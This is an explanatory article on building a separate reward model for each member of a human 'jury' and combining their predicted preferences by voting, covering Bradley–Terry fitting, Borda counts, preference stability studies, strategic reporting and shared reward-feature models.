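# Individual reward models as stand-ins for jurors in human feedback

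## Why a jury of people is replaced by a jury of reward models

An individual reward model is a machine-learned function that imitates one person's preferences. It takes a prompt and an AI system's response and returns a number, which should be higher for responses the person would prefer. Some researchers who want a group of people to decide together how an AI system behaves have proposed building one such model per person and treating the preferences the models predict as votes. The group is called a *jury*, its members *jurors*, and each member's model a *juror model*. The idea combines machine learning with social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision.

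Reward models stand in for jurors because people can't judge responses as fast as a chatbot produces them. Suppose an organisation recruits 30 jurors to oversee a chatbot that produces a million responses a day, and each juror needs 30 seconds to read and judge a response. In an eight-hour day without breaks, a juror can judge 960. If every juror judged every response, one day's output would take the jury about 1,040 working days, or a little over four years. Dividing the responses among the 30 jurors would reduce this to 35 working days each, but then a single juror, rather than a jury, would judge each response. The jurors can judge only a small sample, so some method has to extend their judgements to responses they have never seen.

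### From comparisons to scores

The sample usually consists of pairwise comparisons: a juror reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. People are far better at recognising acceptable behaviour than at writing down rules for it, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, observe. To turn choices into scores, researchers mostly rely on the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption about how choices arise. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores of two responses, the probability that a person prefers A to B is

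$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, a lead of 1 gives 73 percent and a lead of 3 gives 95 percent. Under this model, people can therefore contradict themselves, mostly when the scores are close.

Training a reward model, typically a neural network, uses this formula in reverse to infer scores from choices. For each recorded comparison, the training program computes a penalty, the logarithm of 1 + e^−(winner's score − loser's score). The penalty is about 0.05 if the network scores the winner 3 points higher than the loser, and about 3.05 if it scores the winner 3 points lower. The program adjusts the network to make the total penalty small. Because the network computes scores from the text, it can then score responses that nobody has compared.

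Each person who compares chatbot responses sees only a tiny part of an endless supply, so their preferences have to be generalised to responses they haven't seen. An election avoids this problem because it has a fixed list of candidates, and every voter can rank all of them. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) therefore separates generalising preferences from deciding how to combine the preferences of people who disagree. The paper reports that research had concentrated almost entirely on generalisation.

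### What pooling hides

In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers put everyone's comparisons into one dataset without regard to who made them and train a single pooled reward model. They then train the chatbot to produce responses that this model scores highly.

If 51 of 100 jurors choose a blunt answer, A, over a gentle one, B, the Bradley–Terry fit puts A ahead by ln(51/49), or 0.04. The same 0.04 could come from jurors who barely care, each picking A 51 percent of the time, or from two camps that each find the other's choice intolerable. One comparison per person, with no further information, is not enough to distinguish these populations. Halpern and colleagues report that in simplified linear models, two comparisons from each person are enough, under mild conditions, to recover how preferences are distributed across the population. So it matters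 whether the dataset records who made each choice.

Later stages can make the loss worse. In the idealised case, RLHF multiplies a response's original probability by e^(β*r) and then rescales, where r is the response's reward score and β sets how hard the training pushes towards high scores. With β at 100, a reward lead of 0.04 multiplies the odds of A over B by about 55. Many developers also replace split judgements with the majority's label before training, so a 51 to 49 split enters the data as 100 to 0.

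With more than two responses, pooling also amounts to a voting rule called the *Borda count*. A response's Borda count is the average probability that a person prefers it to the other responses in the set. In an election, a ballot that ranks *m* candidates gives *m* − 1 points to the first, *m* − 2 to the second and so on. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that a pooled reward model ranks responses exactly by their Borda counts, given unlimited comparisons spread evenly over all pairs and a model free to give each response any score. At the best fit, each response's predicted average win rate equals its observed one, and the predicted rate rises with the score, so ranking by score gives the same order as ranking by Borda count. The underlying identity goes back to Ernst Zermelo's work on ranking players in tournaments.

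Language models produce many paraphrases, and adding one can change which response the pooled model scores highest, even if no juror changes their mind. For example, if a third response, C, is a slightly worse paraphrase of B, the 51 jurors who prefer A rank the responses A, B, C and the other 49 rank them B, C, A. A still beats each rival 51 to 49, for an average win rate of 51 percent. B wins 49 percent of the time against A and every time against C, for an average of 74.5 percent, so the pooled model now scores B highest.

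Borda may well be the right policy for a public chatbot, because it favours responses that most people find acceptable and marks down those that split the population, though the classic complaint is that it rewards blandness. But developers who pool their data have not chosen Borda, and they may not be getting it, because a real reward model has to score all responses with one shared set of parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, in the linear case, such a model can rank a response below one that every annotator likes less.

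Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the harm to people with a hypothetical chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its customers come from richer families and would mildly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Poorer students strongly need this information, but they are outnumbered, so training removes it. Recording who made each judgement would not be enough to restore it, because a majority vote among models of individual students would also leave out the grant. But the operators could then see which students were losing out and choose a rule that protects a minority.

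The same researchers also measured the effect of pooling on real data, in which the disagreement came from the raters' instructions rather than from differences between people. For half of the comparisons, Anthropic had asked raters to choose the more helpful response, and for the other half, the more harmless one. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and one on the mixture, then tested all three on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer above the safe one on 52.4 percent of the prompts, the harmlessness model on 3.7 percent, and the pooled model on 25.1 percent. The pooled model kept most of the ability to recognise helpful answers, which the harmlessness model lacked, so pooling produced a compromise of sorts, though nobody had chosen the balance between the two goals.

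### The alternative cycle

The alternative keeps the jurors apart until the moment of decision. It has five steps.

1. The organisers recruit jurors.
2. Each juror compares pairs of responses, and the organisers store every comparison with the identity of the juror who made it.
3. A training program fits a juror model to each juror's comparisons.
4. When a new prompt arrives, the AI system drafts several candidate responses, and each juror model scores and thereby ranks them.
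5. A voting rule combines the rankings and returns one winner.

Suppose each of the 30 jurors makes 50 comparisons in an hour. The jury's total work is then 30 hours, done once, instead of four years for each day's output. With ten candidates per prompt, the juror models compute 300 scores before the system answers. If a larger jury splits 51–49, the final step now receives all 100 ballots, so the organisers can see the split and change the voting rule or give some jurors more weight.

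A juror model fitted in isolation learns from only 50 comparisons, while a pooled reward model learns from all 1,500. Step 3 is therefore the weak point, and the scheme is only as good as the resemblance between the models and the people.

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024), a position paper, is an early statement of the cycle for language models. It proposes an "individual preference model", which takes a prompt, a response and a list of facts about a person, and predicts the rating that person would give. The same model is used for everyone. Jury learning, an earlier method, also gives a shared model descriptions of the jurors. Without the facts about the person, the individual preference model becomes an ordinary pooled reward model.

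Conitzer and colleagues propose several ways to use the predictions. Developers could combine the predicted ratings of a representative sample of people into one score and continue with reinforcement learning. They could instead run "simulated collective decisions", in which a voting rule picks a winning response from the predicted ratings and the developers train the chatbot to imitate the winners. The most radical version skips this training. For each user prompt, the system generates many candidate responses, predicts many different people's ratings of each one, and returns the winner of the simulated vote. Conitzer and colleagues report no experiments with these methods, and they state as a hope the central assumption that the model could simulate any evaluator who resembles those in its training data. More recent work, including Freedman's *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), has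 begun to build such systems, so far with simulated jurors.

### Cars and food donations

The scheme is older than chatbots. Computer scientists call it *virtual democracy*, and Procaccia (2026) teaches it in a Harvard lecture, *Social Choice and AI*, as data collection, learning and aggregation. In 2017 Vincent Conitzer and colleagues had suggested "letting our models of multiple people's moral values vote over the relevant alternatives". Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built such a system for self-driving cars whose brakes have failed. Their data came from the Moral Machine website, where 1.3 million visitors had made 18 million choices about whom such a car should spare. They described each outcome by 23 numbers, such as how many children or dogs would die, and fitted 23 weights to each visitor. Because a car has a split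 second to decide, they then averaged all the weights into one summary model. Its choice matched a Borda vote over the separate models in 98.2 percent of tests with two options and 95.1 percent with ten. This shows that the summary model closely matches the vote, but not that each separate model accurately represented its visitor's views. Visitors had supplied only about 14 comparisons each, fewer than the 23 weights to be fitted. In simulations with 20 voters and 30 comparisons each, the learned models picked the correct collective winner 84.3 percent of the time when each voter had ten weights, and 74.6 percent with twenty. Averaging also makes the vote largely redundant, since every common voting rule accepts the option that the summary model scores highest.

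Two years later, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues tried the idea in *WeBuildAI* on a small jury with a real stake in the outcome. 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh, matches surplus food from shops and canteens with charities, but 20 percent of the charities were receiving 70 percent of the donations. Twenty-three staff, donors, volunteer drivers and charity employees took part. In an hour-long first session, each answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two charities should get a donation, given eight factors such as travel time and local poverty, and 13 of them later answered 50 to 100 more. For every donation, each person's model ranked all the charities, a Borda count combined the rankings, and a human dispatcher chose from the top twelve. Participants also decided how much voting power each group should have, giving staff 46 percent and donors 11 percent on average. On past donations,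 the system spread food more evenly than the dispatchers had, without longer drives. On 50 new questions, the models learned from comparisons matched people's own answers 83 percent of the time on average across 14 people, with a range of 56 to 94 percent. One charity employee rejected a model that matched 90 percent of his answers and chose scoring rules he had written himself, which matched 76 percent, because he thought policy should rest on principles and distrusted his own case-by-case choices.

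## What a juror's choices reveal about their utility function

A juror model estimates a juror's *utility function*, a numerical scale that gives higher scores to the options the juror prefers. Nobody can observe this scale, so training has to infer the scores from the juror's choices. Many different utility functions produce exactly the same choices and cannot be distinguished even with unlimited data. The juror may also have no stable utility function, or may not be answering the question the organisers meant to ask. The charity employee in Pittsburgh who distrusted his own case-by-case choices had a version of this worry.

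### Scores without a zero or a unit

In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a juror prefers one answer to another for the same prompt depends only on the difference between their scores. If a juror's scores for A and B are 5 and 4, A has a 73 percent chance of winning, and scores of 105 and 104 give the same chance. Adding a constant to all of a juror's scores for a prompt therefore changes no predicted choice, even if the constant differs between prompts. So a score of 5 for an answer about tax and 3 for an answer about grief does not mean that the juror was happier with the tax answer. The scores also cannot show that a juror finds every answer unacceptable, unless the options include a refusal or something else the juror could rank above the rest.

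*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) examines how much ambiguity about the reward function remains even with unlimited data, for several kinds of data including comparisons. It defines an ambiguity as harmless if every reward function that fits the data gives the same result in the intended use. The constant that a juror's choices leave undetermined is harmless in this sense to a jury that picks one response per prompt, because adding the same number to every candidate's score doesn't change their order. It can matter when an AI system acts over many steps. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) shows that in tasks of variable length, two reward functions that differ by a constant can favour different behaviour while predicting identical preferences. For instance, a small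 bonus on every step gives the system a reason to prolong the task.

The scale has no fixed unit either. Researchers often write the formula with an extra number, the *rationality parameter* β, which measures how reliably a person picks the option they value more:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (r(A) - r(B))}}$$

A juror whose rationality, β, is 0 picks at random, and one with a large β almost always picks the option with higher utility. If a juror picks A over B 73 percent of the time, the utility gap could be 1 with a β of 1, or 2 with a β of 0.5. In the second case the juror cares twice as much about the difference but chooses less reliably for a gap of any given size. A juror's choices can determine only the product of the gap and β, however many comparisons the juror makes. Training programs usually set β to 1, so any difference in rationality changes the size of the learned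 scores.

The missing unit does not affect the outcome when a jury votes with rankings. In the system that Freedman describes, a juror model scores a response by multiplying a few of its features by the juror's weights and adding the results. Multiplying all of one juror's weights by the same positive number multiplies every score by that number, so the ranking stays the same. Each juror's ballot, and the winner under any voting rule that uses only rankings, therefore depend on the proportions among the juror's weights and not on their overall size. The overall size still matters during fitting, when it "plays the role of the rationality parameter" if β is set to 1.

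Adding up scores across jurors is riskier. Suppose one juror's model puts A 3 points above B, and two other jurors' models each put B 1 point above A. The sum favours A by 1 point, though two of the three jurors prefer B. The same choices could arise because the first juror cares three times as much as each of the others, or because all three care equally and the first chooses three times as consistently. In the second case, the sum should have favoured B.

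Some ways of combining scores don't depend on the scale or zero point of each juror's scores. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) mentions one from John Nash's theory of bargaining. The rule measures each juror's gain over the response that juror scores lowest, multiplies the gains together and picks the response with the largest product. Doubling one juror's scores doubles every product, and a constant added to them cancels out, so neither changes the winner. But each juror's gains depend on which response on the list that juror scores lowest.

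Consistent choices can also give a wrong idea of how much a difference matters to a single juror. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare correcting an obvious spelling mistake with replacing dangerous medical advice with accurate advice. Nearly everyone would choose the improved response in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model treats the two improvements as equally large. They prove that no training method that uses only which response won can always find the AI model a person would like best. Training improves some answers at the expense of others, and a list of wins does not show which answers matter most. In one training run, 27 percent of the prompts they tracked ended up with a worse fit than at the start, although the overall fit improved.

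Whitfill and Slocum asked labellers how much they would pay to turn the worse response into the better one, for more than 25,000 pairs. Labellers reported that this took 6 to 10 percent longer than a plain choice. A model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56 percent less squared error than a model trained on choices. This is decent evidence that the amounts carry information the choices lack, although the test favours the first model, which was trained on the quantity it had to predict. The payments were hypothetical, and the amounts alone do not establish whether one person's preferences are stronger than another's. To put everyone on one scale, Whitfill and Slocum propose dividing each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation, which treats everybody's preferences as about equally strong overall.

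With realistic amounts of data, even the product of gap and rationality can't be estimated precisely. Suppose a juror who picks A over B 73 percent of the time makes that choice ten times. With β set to 1, the gap is 1, but a 95 percent interval centered on that value would run from about −0.4 to 2.4. (The standard error is 1/√(*np*(1 − *p*)), or 0.71 for *n* = 10 and *p* = 0.73.) Narrowing the interval to 0.1 on either side would take about 2,000 repetitions. The order of the two responses is much easier to learn, because B would win most of the ten choices only about 3 percent of the time and tie another 7 percent. In practice, a juror usually sees each pair once, so the estimate has to draw on evidence from similar pairs.

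### Asking the same juror twice

So far we have assumed that each juror has a fixed utility function, even if it is hard to observe. Researchers can test this assumption by asking the same person the same question more than once.

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people recruited online which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of two studies, five facts described each patient: years of life gained, elderly dependants, years on the waiting list, working hours after the transplant and degree of obesity. Six pairs were repeated twice in every session, with the order of the patients and the facts shuffled. Fifty-two participants gave enough answers to analyse. For each repeated pair, the researchers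 measured stability as the share of times a person chose the patient they chose more often.

Stability averaged more than 99 percent on three lopsided pairs, and 85.8, 86.4 and 87.9 percent on three pairs that divided the participants. Someone who tossed a coin at each of a pair's 20 showings would score about 59 percent, so the typical participant's choices were far from random. But only 5 of the 52 participants made the same choice every time on all six pairs.

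Misclicks explain little of this inconsistency. A window asked participants to confirm each choice, and on the repeated pairs they went back less than 2 percent of the time. Answers that departed from a person's usual choice also took longer. On one pair, they averaged 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 for the usual choice. People were least consistent when their own fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. Most of the inconsistency is therefore compatible with a fixed utility function and some noise. Boerstler and colleagues add that a person who wavers may be indifferent between the patients.

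Another analysis in the same paper appears to give less support to a fixed utility function. The researchers fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions on every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed 79.6 percent of the time on average, and models of different people agreed 73.4 percent of the time. This six-point gap may understate how much jurors' preferences differ, because each session model had learned from only 60 answers, while the models of different people had learned from all of each person's sessions. When the researchers generated answers from a rule applied without exception, session models fitted to those answers still agreed only 88.6 percent of the time. More than half of the disagreement within a person could therefore come from having so few answers per session, and a juror model fitted to 50 comparisons would likely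 have the same problem.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a later and larger study, described each patient by eight facts and analysed 404 people who had completed at least three of five sessions. On repeated pairs, participants changed their answers between 6 and 20 percent of the time on average, and more often when some facts favoured one patient and some favoured the other. Models fitted to different sessions agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were (rank correlation −0.12).

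The researchers then split participants at the median on two measures, the steadiness of their answers and the steadiness of their fitted models. The error rate of personal neural networks on unseen choices was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people in the less steady half on both measures than for the 147 in the steadier half on both. Some of that gap is inevitable, because no model can predict random choices. But in the less steady group, errors also grew with the number of questions since training, for three of the four sessions used for training. Constant noise would not produce that pattern, so some of these people had probably changed how they decided.

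Evidence on chatbot responses is thinner and less encouraging. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 participants compared pairs of responses to their own ChatGPT queries, one written with access to facts about them and one without. Ten of them judged 75 of the pairs again after three days and preferred the same response in 68.0 percent of cases. The figure was 73.9 percent when they had first called a response "much better" and 58.6 percent when they had called it "slightly better". The researchers therefore evaluated their reward model only on the clear preferences.

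Self-agreement also limits how accurate a juror model can be. If a juror picks A with probability *p* on each of two independent occasions, the answers agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². Agreement of 0.68 implies a *p* of 0.8. A perfect model, which always predicts the likelier choice, would then be right 80 percent of the time, or somewhat less if *p* varies from pair to pair. This calculation ignores the option of calling two responses about equal, and ten people are a small sample, but it suggests that a model with 75 percent held-out accuracy on such data would be near the maximum possible. The PRISM-X study, which tests models of individual people, includes a self-consistency baseline.

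### Cycles and preferences formed on the spot

Some jurors may choose consistently and still have no utility function. For example, a juror might compare two responses on accuracy, warmth and brevity, and pick whichever wins on two of the three.

| Response | Accuracy | Warmth | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

If a juror always picks A over B, B over C and C over A, no set of scores can match all three choices. The Bradley–Terry model's best fit is to score A, B and C equally and predict 50 percent for every pair, so it can't distinguish this juror, whose choices are fully predictable, from one who chooses at random. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of training methods, explains that cycles occur in human preferences because different attributes dominate different comparisons.

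Occasional cycles could be noise, so a proper test has to use probabilities. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a juror who picks A over B 73 percent of the time, and B over C 73 percent of the time, should pick A over C 88 percent of the time. A weaker condition, *strong stochastic transitivity*, requires only that the last rate be at least as high as the larger of the other two, here 73 percent. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested this condition on choices made by language models, including choices between Moral Machine dilemmas, and found significant violations for every combination of model and dataset. This result doesn't show how often people violate the condition when they judge chatbot responses, but the same test would work on any juror willing to answer enough repeated comparisons.

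A juror may have no preference until someone asks for one. The position paper *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) raises this doubt, drawing on sixty years of research on surveys and decisions. In the 1960s the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave almost unrelated answers when they heard the same political question months apart. He concluded that they had been answering without holding an opinion, and such answers became known as *non-attitudes*. Later experiments found that people sometimes choose A over B but rate B higher when they score the two separately, and that "90% survival" and "10% mortality" lead to different choices. If the format of the question changes how a person ranks the options, no single utility function can explain all of that person's answers.

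Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in two public datasets. In PRISM, which contains people's ratings of chatbot responses, they found 683 cases in which one person had rated two nearly identical exchanges. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20 percent of these cases. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, ratings of similar prompts differed that much in 36 percent of 673 cases. One PRISM participant rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, at 10, 50 and 100. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54. The researchers call the first case a *non-attitude* and the second a *constructed preference*, which a person forms on the spot from whatever seems relevant. The second participant may have been thinking about the answer's balance the first time and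 its evasiveness the next.

Researchers classified 57 percent of 44 inconsistent ratings of identical exchanges as non-attitudes and 32 percent as constructed preferences. These shares do not show how common non-attitudes are among all ratings, because the researchers examined only inconsistent cases and sorted them by their own reading of the content. Unlike comparisons, ratings also drift when a person uses the scale more generously one day without changing their mind about which response is better.

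Under the standard model, someone who picks A in 75 percent of contexts has a weak preference for A, and a reward model should learn that preference. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many constructed preferences, but they object that the same 75 percent could come from a person who has no view, or from one who reacts to wording or to the order of presentation. Removing inconsistent raters can also make a jury stricter. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters judged content 13 points more harmful on average, and filtering out the inconsistent ones reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts.

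Answering can also change what the juror wants. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) cites research in which the act of choosing shifts people's preferences, mostly when these start out weak or uncertain. This may have happened in the kidney study. Participants with steady answers relied on fewer facts over the sessions, and Keswani and colleagues suggest they may have been tired and taking shortcuts, or working out what they cared about. A juror model should follow their earlier answers in the first case and their later ones in the second. The choices look the same in both cases, so the researchers recommend also asking people for their reasons.

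### What the juror thinks the question is

A juror's answers may not reveal their own preferences, even when those preferences are firm. For example, someone who likes blunt replies may think that a public chatbot should be gentle. They would pick the blunt reply if asked which response they would prefer to receive, as participants in the memory study were, but the gentle one if asked how the chatbot should treat everybody. Either set of answers could produce an accurate juror model, but the two models would vote for different replies.

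*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that a person giving feedback can play. In the first, they extend the designers' judgement to new cases, such as when choosing the response that best fits company policy. In the second, they supply evidence about facts or what other people think ("Do you think that most people would find this offensive?"). In the third, they have authority to help decide how the system behaves because they represent the population. A question for this role might begin "As a representative of the community". Many instructions, such as "Evaluate whether this output is offensive", fit all three roles.

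Jurors need to act in the third role, and mixing in the second can distort their vote. Suppose 60 of 100 jurors find a response offensive and all 100 know roughly how opinion divides. If asked for their own decision, they would split 60 to 40. If asked whether most people would be offended, all 100 could truthfully say yes, and no voting rule could protect the minority because its view would be missing from the votes. The role also determines how to judge the answers. Agreement between annotators is a sensible check when they are all estimating the same fact, but jurors with authority may legitimately disagree, so Coyne considers the check inappropriate for them.

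Studies of moral choice frame the question differently. Boerstler and colleagues asked who *should* get the kidney. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), an interview study of the same dilemma, told participants to imagine themselves as decision makers who were also recommending policy for future cases. That is closer to a juror's task, though no real patient depended on the answer.

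Even jurors in the same role can interpret a word differently. One person takes "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that repeating the question does not expose the difference, because each person applies their own meaning consistently. If jurors disagree for this reason, the organisers should rewrite the question before building a separate model for each answer.

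### Jurors who misreport

Jurors who know that their answers will shape an AI system have a reason to answer strategically. According to *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), research on combining diverse preferences has mostly assumed truthful answers, even though jurors can gain by misreporting their preferences under the Borda count implicit in standard RLHF. In the earlier example of the paraphrase, B won the Borda count although 51 of the 100 jurors preferred A. If those 51 falsely rank B last, B's average win rate drops from 74.5 to 49 percent, and A wins with 51 percent. This takes coordination, because at least 48 of them have to join in.

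Under some rules for combining opinions, one person can get the result they want by exaggerating. Park and colleagues consider labellers who report how strongly they favour each of two answers as probabilities that add up to 1. Suppose one labeller's true opinion is 0.6 for the first answer and 0.4 for the second, and everyone else's is 0.2 and 0.8. The rule takes the lowest probability that anyone gives each answer, here 0.2 and 0.4, and rescales them to 1/3 and 2/3. If the lone labeller instead reports 13/15 and 2/15, the lowest values become 0.2 and 2/15, which rescale to 0.6 and 0.4. The group's result then matches the lone labeller's true opinion, however many others there are. A plain average is harder to manipulate. Among 30 jurors, one who exaggerates from 0.6 to 1 moves it by just over 0.01.

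To remove the incentive, Park and colleagues adapt the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism from auction theory. The group's result is whichever opinion has the smallest total distance from all the reports. Each labeller pays a charge equal to the extra distance their report adds between the result and everyone else's reports. For example, suppose three jurors' true probabilities for the first answer are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and distance is the squared difference, so the result is the average.

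| First juror's report | Group result | First juror's own loss | Charge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (truthful) | 0.33 | 0.071 | 0.036 | 0.107 |
| 1.0 (exaggerated) | 0.47 | 0.018 | 0.142 | 0.160 |

Exaggerating brings the result closer to what the first juror wants, but it raises the charge by more than the juror gains. This holds in general because a juror's own loss plus the charge equals the total distance for the whole group, minus an amount the juror cannot influence. The rule minimises the total distance from the reports it receives, so a truthful report makes it minimise exactly what the juror wants to minimise, whatever the others report.

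Park and colleagues suggest that a government could impose the charges through taxes, or that AI companies could adjust what they pay labellers. Either would be awkward for a citizens' jury, because jurors whose views differed more from everyone else's would pay more. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to older schemes such as the Bayesian truth serum, which pay people for truthful answers to subjective questions even though nobody can check the answers. It also reports that work on preference data has found a trade-off between making honesty the best strategy and the quality of the final AI system. The charges also share a difficulty with adding up scores, because the proof assumes that every juror trades distance against money at the same known rate, which a juror's comparisons do not reveal.

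## Fitting a separate reward model for each juror from shared features

Training a separate reward model on each of the 30 jurors' comparisons fails because each model has far more adjustable numbers than its juror has answers. This is true even if the organisers leave a pretrained network with 8 billion parameters unchanged and fit only a new final layer. The network turns each response into an *embedding*, a list of 4,096 numbers, and the final layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. A juror who makes 50 comparisons puts at most 50 constraints on the 4,096 weights, so some set of weights will almost certainly reproduce all 50 answers. The same would happen if the juror had tossed a coin each time, so a perfect fit doesn't show that the model has learned anything about the juror.

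According to *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025), training a separate reward model usually requires thousands of comparisons per person. In the paper's experiments with simulated users, a separate model for each user needed about 25 times as much data as the paper's own method to perform equally well.

### Shared features, personal weights

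Their method assumes that people's preferences differ in a limited number of ways. One network computes a small set of scores for every response, the *reward features*, which all jurors share. A juror's reward is a weighted sum of these features:

$$r_u(x, y) = w_{u,1}\,\phi_1(x, y) + \dots + w_{u,K}\,\phi_K(x, y)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* the response, φ₁ to φ_K the features and *w*_{u,1} to *w*_{u,K} the weights of juror *u*. A juror who likes detail and dislikes warnings would have a positive weight on a feature that tracks detail and a negative weight on one that tracks warnings.

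With eight features, only eight weights have to be fitted from each juror's 50 comparisons. The shared final layer has 8 × 4,096 = 32,768 parameters, and the whole jury's 1,500 comparisons are few for fitting even that layer. A jury of 30 would therefore do better to use features learned from a larger population and fit only each juror's weights.

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to recommender systems. Film ratings can be laid out in a table with a row for each person, a column for each film and a score in every cell. If a few features explain everyone's taste, each row is a mixture of the same few basic rows, and mathematicians call the table *low-rank*. A program can then fill in the whole table from a small share of the cells. A chatbot's table would need a column for every possible text, which nobody could store, so a network computes the features from the text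 instead.

Three groups published this design in 2025. Bose and colleagues called it LoRe, for low-rank reward modelling, and Shenfeld and colleagues called it PReF. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues called it a reward-feature model in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, which describes the other two as concurrent proposals of the same architecture. Barreto and colleagues focus on how the error depends on the amount of data, while Shenfeld and colleagues focus on making the training reliable.

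Training adjusts the features and everyone's weights together. For comparison *i* by juror *u*, let *d*_{u,i} be the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one. The training program minimises

$$\sum_{u} \sum_{i} \log\left(1 + e^{-w_u \cdot d_{u,i}}\right)$$

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. This is the penalty used for a pooled reward model, except that each juror's own weights now determine the winner's lead.

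In this sum, a juror who makes 200 comparisons has ten times as much influence on the features as one who makes 20. Bose and colleagues divide each person's part of the sum by the number of comparisons they made, so that everybody counts equally, which seems better for a jury.

The fitting is harder because it multiplies unknown weights by unknown features. Suppose one weight times one feature value should equal 1. Then 1 × 1 and −1 × −1 both fit perfectly, but the point halfway between them, 0 × 0, gives 0. With thousands of such products, training runs that start from different random values can end at different solutions, some of which fit poorly.

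Shenfeld and colleagues therefore start from a *singular value decomposition*, which gives a good low-rank approximation of the table of recorded choices, and they penalise large juror weights. Leaving out either step made the results vary more from run to run. The decomposition needs several people to have judged the same pairs. Most public datasets lack this overlap, so Shenfeld and colleagues used language models to simulate additional users.

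Features taken from an ordinary pooled reward model work poorly for fitting a separate model to each juror. In simulations by Barreto and colleagues, reweighting those features for new users predicted the users' choices no better than the pooled model did.

### Adding a juror

Adding a juror once the features exist is called *adaptation*. The program freezes the features and minimises the same sum over the new juror's weights alone. This is *logistic regression*, a standard statistical method. The problem is now convex, so the program can't get stuck in a poor solution.

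Take two features, detail and warnings, and a juror who makes three choices:

- The first chosen response scores 1 higher on detail than the rejected one and the same on warnings, so the difference is (1, 0).
- The second has more detail and fewer warnings, giving (1, −1).
- The third has the same detail and fewer warnings, giving (0, −1).

If the weights start at (0, 0), the model gives each choice a probability of 50 percent. One step of gradient descent, with step size 1, multiplies each difference by the probability the model gave to the rejected response and adds the results to the weights:

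$$0.5 \times \left[(1, 0) + (1, -1) + (0, -1)\right] = (1, -1)$$

The chosen response in the second comparison now leads by 1 × 1 + (−1) × (−1) = 2, and the logistic function turns this lead into a probability of 0.88. The other two chosen responses each lead by 1, which gives a probability of 0.73.

These weights already predict all three choices correctly, so each doubling of them increases every lead and reduces the total penalty. No finite weights give the best fit, and a program that kept taking steps would predict the juror's choices with near certainty after only three answers. Such data, which statisticians call *separable*, are common when each juror answers only a few questions.

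Freedman prevents this with a *ridge penalty*, which adds λ times the sum of the squared weights:

$$\hat w = \arg\min_{w}\; \sum_{i} \log\left(1 + e^{-w \cdot d_i}\right) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

Larger weights can improve the first term only until it reaches zero, while the second term grows without limit, so the best weights are finite. The total also curves upwards in every direction, so there is exactly one best set of weights. In the example, the results are:

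| λ | Weights | Probability of first and third choices | Probability of second choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | grow without limit | approaches 1 | approaches 1 |
| 0.05 | (1.76, −1.76) | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | (0.59, −0.59) | 0.64 | 0.77 |

Freedman uses a λ of 0.5 with simulated jurors. In this example, both penalties produce the same ranking of any set of responses, so the choice between them would not affect the juror's ballot. When the juror's answers are less symmetrical, the penalty can also change the proportions between the weights, which can change the ballot.

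Collecting more answers from a juror cannot make up for a missing feature. If a juror cares whether a response cites its sources and no combination of features tracks citations, adaptation can only approximate this preference using the existing features.

### How many features, and whether weights can be negative

The model needs enough features to represent how jurors differ, but having too many can remove the benefit of sharing them. If there are as many features as jurors, training can give each juror a private feature and ignore the rest, which amounts to training a separate model for each juror without sharing. Barreto and colleagues warn of this and recommend limiting the number of features or penalising complexity.

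Shenfeld and colleagues found little improvement beyond six features when they had 40 answers from each simulated user. The singular values of the training data, which measure how much each additional feature would explain, levelled off at about the same point, so organisers could use them to choose the number of features in advance. Bose and colleagues instead tried feature counts between 2 and 50 and kept the one that best predicted held-out comparisons.

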